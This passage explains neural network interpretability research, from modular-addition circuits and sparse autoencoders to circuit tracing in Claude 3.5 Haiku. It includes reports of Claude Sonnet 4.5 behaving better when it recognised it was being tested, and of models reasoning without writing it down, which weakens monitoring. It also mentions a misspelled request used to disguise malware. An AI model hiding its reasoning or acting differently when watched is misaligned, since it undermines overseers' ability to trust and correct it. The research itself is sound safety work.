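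The method the network had learned places the numbers around a circle. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then has the angle wa, and its position on the circle is (cos wa, sin wa). Adding 113 to a number turns it through exactly k full circles and brings it back to the same place, so the circle takes care of the "modulo 113" part. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

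cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

A third compares the sum with each possible answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

The cosine of w(a + b − c) is never larger than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c equals a + b modulo 113.

Take 50 + 80 with k = 14, which makes each step around the circle about 44.6°. The number 50 is at 70.1°, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940. The number 80 is at 328.1°, with a cosine of 0.849 and a sine of −0.528. The identities give:

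cos w(a + b) = 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.79

sin w(a + b) = 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle of 17. The right answer therefore scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° come to almost exactly one full circle. A single frequency would leave very little room for error. The network used five, and a rival that does well on one of them usually does badly on another:

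| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The totals count all five frequencies equally, while the real network gives some a little more weight than others.

### Testing the explanation

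Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies throughout the network. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. They then altered the network to see whether it really depended on them:

| Change to the network | Effect on its loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | rises by 3 per cent |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | falls by 70 per cent |
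| Block the ten signals (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the output stage reads | rises to 5.27 |

A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so blocking the ten signals made this network worse than guessing. Removing the other frequencies improved it, so the part the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful.

The explanation also accounted for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much saved copies of the network from earlier in training relied on the five frequencies. The network had been developing the circle method since about pass 1,400, long before its accuracy on unseen sums improved. Accuracy then jumped when training, which penalised large weights, removed the answers the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier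 stages. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when a jump would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "clock" and found that similar networks often use another one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention stage so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. These networks did not add the two angles. They took the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

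(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same holds with sines in place of the first and last cosines. The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the angle needed, or directly opposite, and the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with very simple operations, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 30°, for instance, the first is 0.37 and the second is 0.5. The score for each answer is then:

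|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" method, because the midpoint falls inside one of several slices of the circle and the slice gives the answer. Unlike the clock method, it cannot distinguish between the sums of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A pizza network gets around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With a single circle, one such network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right.

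There is strong evidence that the network used the pizza method. Its scores depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, that formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Gradient training can therefore produce two different mechanisms for the same task, as evolution did with C1 and C2.

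However, the well-known explanation of modular addition covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to do it. Clean circles of numbers appeared in 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer networks and in between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to be analysed in detail later.

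The pizza account also needed correcting. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in a pizza network's complete set of scores, compared with 86 per cent for the pizza formula. Most neurons also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helped most when the two numbers were nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such signals but thought they made little difference to the network's answers.

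*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract method. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is the one these sets have in common. Remainders can identify a number in a similar way. The only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

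This view explains why a few frequencies are enough. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, six random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer modulo 113 scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. But the abstract method leaves out the details that distinguish clocks from pizzas, so it can't show which sums a particular network is most likely to get wrong.

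Other recent papers examine why training finds these frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that its theory correctly predicts that a simple two-layer network learns them one at a time, starting with the strongest in the data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's final frequency to its random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that an idealised network of this kind becomes almost certain to add correctly as its number of neurons grows.

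The circle method also appears in networks that do other things. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports almost exactly the expected pattern in a neuron of a network trained on a larger task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric terms in a network that receives its numbers as images and draws the answer. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are also hopeful about understanding networks in general. They argue that the main obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity", because researchers can measure everything that happens during training. But the theory they expect would mostly predict averages and would not explain each network in detail.

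### From explanation to proof

Nanda and colleagues had worked out what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons in pizza networks double the angle by estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an area proportional to the cosine the network needs.

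When the researchers checked every input, the rectangles were off by only 3 to 5 per cent. From the weights alone, without running through the inputs, they could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. They knew that the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had introduced this kind of test with an easier task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their one-layer transformers had no layer of neurons after the attention stage. The explanation is simple: the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write proofs that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy.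 Each proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. The averages below cover 151 trained networks:

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The most compact kind of proof, whose length grows most slowly as the range of numbers increases, guaranteed only about 28 per cent. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and they do provide the figure a short account needs.

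Much of the shortfall in the 28 per cent guarantee comes from small irregularities in the weights, so it does not mean that the explanation misses 72 per cent of the network. These irregularities hardly matter in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where the errors they cause all add up. Gross and colleagues could rule this out only by doing the full calculation. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't add up. If so, a person could understand a network's method perfectly and still have no short proof that it works.

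### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets an even stricter standard. It considers an explanation good if someone can use it to calculate a network's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by testing random inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, most of which have not been explained to this standard. Several have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

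A network with 10 weights is enough for a list of two numbers. ARC's researchers deduced from those weights that it makes about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They "more-or-less" understand a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers. But they could not understand a network with 432 weights, which handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers explained five of the network's 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others do the same but leave out an earlier number, which helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. This meets part of Lillicrap and Kording's test because the new network needed no training, but most of the trained network's neurons did not match the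 handmade ones. Volunteers soon worked out more of the neurons, though their first accounts were also partial.

How hard a network is to explain depends on more than its size. The modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 weights, but most of its neurons do the same thing at different angles and frequencies, so one formula describes hundreds of them. In ARC's network, most neurons connect to many others and follow no such pattern.

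### Who does the analysis

Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis needed "significant amounts of manual effort", but not how many hours it took. AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave AI agents 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the agents' explanations could be compared with the right ones. Khan and colleagues also told the agents which parts of each transformer mattered, usually only one or two. The agents observed each part, proposed what it did, and altered it to test the proposal.

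The best agent chose the right label from five options for 79 per cent of the parts. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 per cent. Another agent correctly described the overall task for 83 per cent of the transformers. The agents did worse at describing the parts in detail, and none averaged above 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but tested them badly or wrote code that failed. The study used models from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

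Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a network circuit that adds three numbers inside Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. One agent correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten parts. That result is harder to interpret because researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, and the agent may have been recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude could list the parts of another published network circuit, and what each one does, without running any experiments.

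## Large language models

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, like the network that learned modular addition, but they have many more layers and often billions of weights, and they perform many tasks. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers had to find better parts to study before they could explain much.

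### Why single neurons mislead

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something recognisable, such as the city of Dallas or a number ending in 6. Features don't each have their own neuron. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that a model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

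Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each feature switches on a different pair of them. Four neurons make six pairs, so the layer can hold six features. If only neurons 1 and 2 are on, the feature assigned to that pair must be active. But if all four neurons are on, the active features could be 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3, and the activity doesn't show which. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. That is usually true of text, since a sentence about cricket seldom involves tax law or chemistry. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of neurons, and 1,000 neurons make 499,500 pairs.

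Each neuron in this example belongs to three features. Recording neuron 1 would show it responding to three unrelated things, and lesioning it would damage all three features. Single lesions of the microprocessor were misleading in a similar way.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the activities of one layer, x, and converts them into a much longer list of feature activities, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list. Each feature i has an activity aᵢ and a fixed pattern dᵢ across the layer's neurons, and the rebuilt activity x̂ is the sum of aᵢdᵢ over all the features. One common loss function is:

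L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activity, so it penalises lost information. The second term penalises feature activity, which favours explanations that use few features at a time. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length of each pattern, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing x̂ by doubling every pattern and halving every feature's activity.

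The table compares three ways of explaining the activity 1, 1, 0, 0 in the four-neuron layer, with λ set to 0.1.

| Explanation | Error term | Penalty term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature that uses neurons 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two features, one for each neuron | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No features | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |

The first explanation has the lower loss, and it is correct here. But the loss doesn't measure whether the features are the ones the model uses. Training finds a set of features that reconstructs the activity with low loss, and researchers then label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

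An autoencoder describes the activity in a layer, but not how that activity leads to activity in the next layer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used a related model called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features is computed from the input to one layer of neurons and helps to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. Its loss has the same two parts, but the penalty for each feature is λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ), where c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a very active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one, so the total penalty is closer to a count of the active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

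To trace how the model reached a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues:

1. run the model on a prompt and record which features are active;
2. hold the attention stages, which move information between tokens, as they were in that run;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one;
4. add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's real activity;
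5. remove whatever has little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 contributes 0.6 through a weight of 0.3. When attention is held fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

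### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest traces is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model works out the size of the answer and its last digit separately:

| Step | Size of the answer | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | roughly how large each one is | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | about 36 plus about 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

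The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The model can't go straight from two numbers to their sum, because a feature adds up its inputs. Its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 must equal its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4, since the same four numbers contribute to both sides. If the feature is active for both sums that make 5, at least one total on the other side must also be positive, so the feature will also respond to a sum that makes 4 or 6. The model therefore needs a middle step, with intermediate features for narrower combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. In effect it has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

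Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by reversing groups of features, setting each feature's activity to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate of the sum but not the last digit. Reversing the "ends in 6" feature changed the last digit and left the estimate intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 plus 9. But when they reversed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 plus 6 would give a last digit of 2. The trace evidently predicts which half of the calculation will fail better than it predicts the resulting wrong answer.

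Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same feature for 6 plus 9 active in a list of references with no plus sign, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the label describes what the feature does, because nobody chose the feature with journals in mind.

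Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. A trace of that conversation showed the same features as before, so the model had described the method taught in schools instead of its own. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it did so.

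### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The figure is a rough estimate by the people who built the method, and they judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying".

The error nodes show more objectively what is missing. For the largest Haiku transcoder, the average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the neurons of a smaller research model with transcoder features, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Error nodes make the graph for a particular prompt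 add up correctly, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malicious software, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the analysts could not trace the source of the refusal.

Holding attention fixed hides other steps completely. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marked B as correct. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, which is the main point of interest.

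The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To describe a general tendency to say "during", an analyst has to group many features by hand, and another analyst might group them differently. Labels can be wrong too. Even for addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, the researchers at first misread several features from the text examples alone. For instance, they took the feature for 6 plus 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. They expected such mistakes to be much more common for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal.

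Shortening a graph makes it less complete. Completeness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the influence on a graph's important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or discarded nodes. Cutting one graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.70, and 55 nodes is still a lot to hold in mind for the choice of one token.

### Simple probes did better

Sparse autoencoders attracted much research in 2024, partly because people hoped they would reveal the features a model actually uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check the results against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a practical test, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model.

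The standard tool for detecting harmful intent is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the prompt as showing harmful intent if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. The probe may rely on accidental patterns in those examples, so Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of prompt.

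They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in an alarming text. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion weights.

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the layer's full activity | almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt |
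| One autoencoder feature | could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | fitted the training prompts, but did clearly worse on new kinds |
| The same, after more autoencoder training on chats | closed about half the gap |
| Linear probe on the activity that the autoencoder rebuilt | also clearly worse on new kinds |

The last result is the most damaging. That probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept, so the autoencoder must have lost information about harmful intent. The features did help by exposing a formatting difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts that a probe could have exploited, though Smith and colleagues thought they could have found it without the features.

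Other studies also found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels report that adding autoencoder probes to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, even when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity, but the result shows that an autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without having found the true features.

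These failures undermined the hope that one tool would turn any activity in a model into a readable list. They do not undo the trace of 36 + 59, which rests on changes to the model itself and not on reconstruction error. A probe can detect that a prompt is harmful, but it doesn't show how the model recognises harm, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single feature for harm.

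### From full explanation to useful results

Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoders a lower priority, and by the end of 2025 their team had changed its aims as well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to explain a network completely. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had attacked the ambitious programme more broadly earlier that year.)

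The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's activity differed between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that difference while the model took the tests. This partly suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

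The researchers needed only a direction in the model's activity that they could turn down, not an explanation of how the model recognised a test. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than the simple difference. As Google DeepMind acknowledges for this kind of work, altering a model's activity can have side effects, so further checks are needed to show that the new behaviour is what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. Even so, the audit was valuable because it showed that a score of zero could not be trusted.

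Google DeepMind gives several reasons for thinking that complete explanations are still far off. Approximation errors show no sign of disappearing. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, which involves far more computation than choosing a single token. They also show "self-repair", where other parts make up for one that researchers have disabled, like the two neurons that back each other up, but in a network with billions of weights. The team does not say that full explanation is impossible. It treats the pursuit of one as one bet among several, and wants to judge it by what it helps people do.

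### Networks trained to be readable

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field should keep pursuing the ambitious goal of fully explaining how models work. He argues that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, including in the cases that matter most, such as whether it is secretly working against its users. A full account of the mechanism could show which explanation is right. He compares the usual methods to looking for a fault in a program by printing one value at a time, when a debugger would show everything at once. He also expects deep explanations to last longer, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

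His main evidence comes from weight-sparse transformers, which he and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2025. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so this constraint favors networks that keep those computations separate.

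One network had to finish strings in Python code, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. Its method is short enough to describe in full:

1. One neuron responds to any quotation mark.
2. A second neuron responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones.
3. An attention stage uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
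4. The network outputs the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues tested such a network circuit by fixing each part of the model outside it at that part's average activity across the training text. The circuit still did the task. Across their simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

Gao also compares them with a well-known 2022 analysis of how an ordinary language model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. That circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, the units that make up an attention stage. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the analysis did not cover the layers of neurons. Gao says that half a dozen channels and neurons are now enough for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and that a person can often understand the result in a day.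 This comparison is looser than the 16-fold figure because both the tasks and the networks differ.

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. At a fixed size, a network with sparser weights is worse at predicting text. Larger sparse networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Commercial models have billions. Even in the small networks, a neuron picked at random is much harder to read than those in the chosen circuits.

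These networks also differ from the models that people use, which remain as hard to understand as before. Gao hopes to narrow the gap by linking a sparse network to part of an existing model, or by finding patterns in small networks that recur in large ones. The second idea is attractive because it would give analysts familiar parts to look for.

A harder objection to "full" understanding is that a language model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Someone might instead try to answer one question at a time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which brings back all the detail they had hoped to ignore. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the benefits would justify the attempt and that researchers can measure their progress. He reports that every existing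 method now scores zero on the strictest measures.

Researchers have not settled the argument. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a 2026 meeting at a major machine learning conference, centres the programme on the debate between the two camps.

### Hard problems without written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and developers rely on it to check what a model is doing. It is useful only if it includes the reasoning that led to the answer.

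In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch an AI system doing something undesirable. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved in the same test would take such a student about six minutes.

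In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models become better at reasoning without writing it out when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

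Circuit tracing was designed to show reasoning that a model doesn't write down. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step towards "Austin", though the model never wrote "Texas". That is a chain of two steps in a small model from 2024. A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes is likely to need many more steps, and error nodes or hidden attention steps could break the trace at any of them.

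### Asking the four questions of a large model

Anyone who has a language model's weights can observe all its parts, just as with a small network. For many commercial models, only the company's staff and people it gives access can do so. Outsiders can study models whose weights are public, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing several of them. Lack of access is a contingent obstacle, since a company could quickly remove it.

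Properties of large language models are harder to establish than those of sorting networks or small transformers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, too many to test, and nobody has a compact proof that covers a model of this size. Researchers therefore rely on evidence from samples. The linear probe for harmful intent was almost perfect on several thousand prompts, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't guarantee that it will classify the next prompt correctly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

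Researchers can find the causal roles of some features on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that their graphs predicted between pairs of features with the measured effect on one feature of disabling the other, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers. Nobody can yet list the parts of a large model and say what each one does across all its uses.

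A short account of the whole is still out of reach, and researchers are only beginning to agree on how to recognise one. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that adds two lengths:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

An explanation's corrections are what must be added to it to recover the model's real behaviour. A one-line explanation of a language model would need corrections about as long as the model. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit, and they require it to match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They say that current methods only approximate this match.

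At least some individual outputs seem to have short explanations. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of its output. But that small part may differ between inputs, and a separate explanation for every prompt would not be a short explanation of the model.

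Much of a language model's bulk may also be data, like the entries in a telephone directory, and the Dallas example suggests that the model applies one rule to some of it. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the step from a state to its capital still worked with a different state. The step was less uniform than a directory lookup, however, because they had to activate the replacement features more strongly to change the answer when the replacement was not an American state.

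## Arguments that some systems cannot be explained, and the replies

Nobody has found a short account of how a large language model works, but that doesn't show that none exists. Several writers have tried to settle the matter by argument. Some of their arguments use theorems, and the main question is what those theorems imply about real networks.

### An exact explanation can't be much shorter than the system

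Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose g matches f on every input. Then g and f are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

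This theorem implies fundamental opacity only if we also assume both that the shortest program for a large model is too long to understand and that a good explanation must match the model everywhere. Neither assumption is certain.

The shortest program that reproduces a model's outputs may be much smaller than the model's file. The network that learned to add modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but if it gets every sum right, a one-line program computes the same function. No general procedure can calculate K, the length of the shortest program, so nobody can work out how much shorter a large model's shortest program is than its weights. K depends only on inputs and outputs, so a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that both add correctly have the same K, although they work differently. The theorem therefore limits how short an exact replacement for a model can be, and such a replacement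 need not describe how the model works.

An explanation can also be wrong in some cases and still be good. For example, a program that adds two numbers from 0 to 999 might give arbitrary wrong answers for 100 of the million possible pairs. An exact description needs the rule for addition and a list of the exceptions, which take about 31 bits each. The rule alone is much shorter, and it wrongly predicts the program's output for only one pair in 10,000. That would be good enough for most purposes, but if the program controlled a drug pump, its users would want the list of exceptions too.

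For some functions, every short explanation is badly wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose an output of 0 or 1 for each string of n bits. A full table of the outputs takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao's proof shows that any explanation less than about 18 per cent as long as the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the table, but this is too strong, because a table that stores 60 per cent of the outputs and answers 0 for the rest is wrong on only about 20 per cent. But a network that does well on examples it never saw in training can't have learned a function like this, because past coin tosses don't help predict later ones.

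Rao also shows that the description needed to explain a smooth function may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One method is to divide each input's range into ten parts and list an output for every combination, which takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Only the worst-case functions need such a list, however. The average of ten inputs, for example, is a smooth function that can be described in one line.

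Explanations that cover less can be shorter. Rao proves that explaining a model's behaviour near one input is never harder than explaining all of its behaviour. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the output hardly changes, so a single number will do, but such an explanation is almost useless. Some questions about the whole model also have short answers. For example, a lending model either uses an applicant's postcode in some cases or never does, however complicated the model is. The theorem does not limit the length of such answers, although proving that the model never uses the postcode might require checking all of it.

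Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the model to the argument. They prove that, apart from small terms:

log perplexity + length of a faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

Log perplexity is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it is low for a good model. An answer's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. An explanation is faithful if a program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired accuracy.

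The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can help compress the right answers. Someone could write down the explanation, then write the answer in a code that gives likely answers short codewords. Together these describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If right answers have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 300 bits, a faithful explanation must be at least about 700 bits long.

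Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are never completely faithful. This is sensible advice, but the inequality supports it less than it seems to when the output is text. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so an answer's complexity is never much more than its length. If answers are typically a page long, the inequality rules out only faithful explanations shorter than about a page, and people can read much more than that. The inequality matters more when answers contain a lot of arbitrary data. If a model could recite 10,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers in one answer, a faithful explanation would take about 29 kilobytes, even if one sentence could describe the model's method.

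### Having to run a system to predict it

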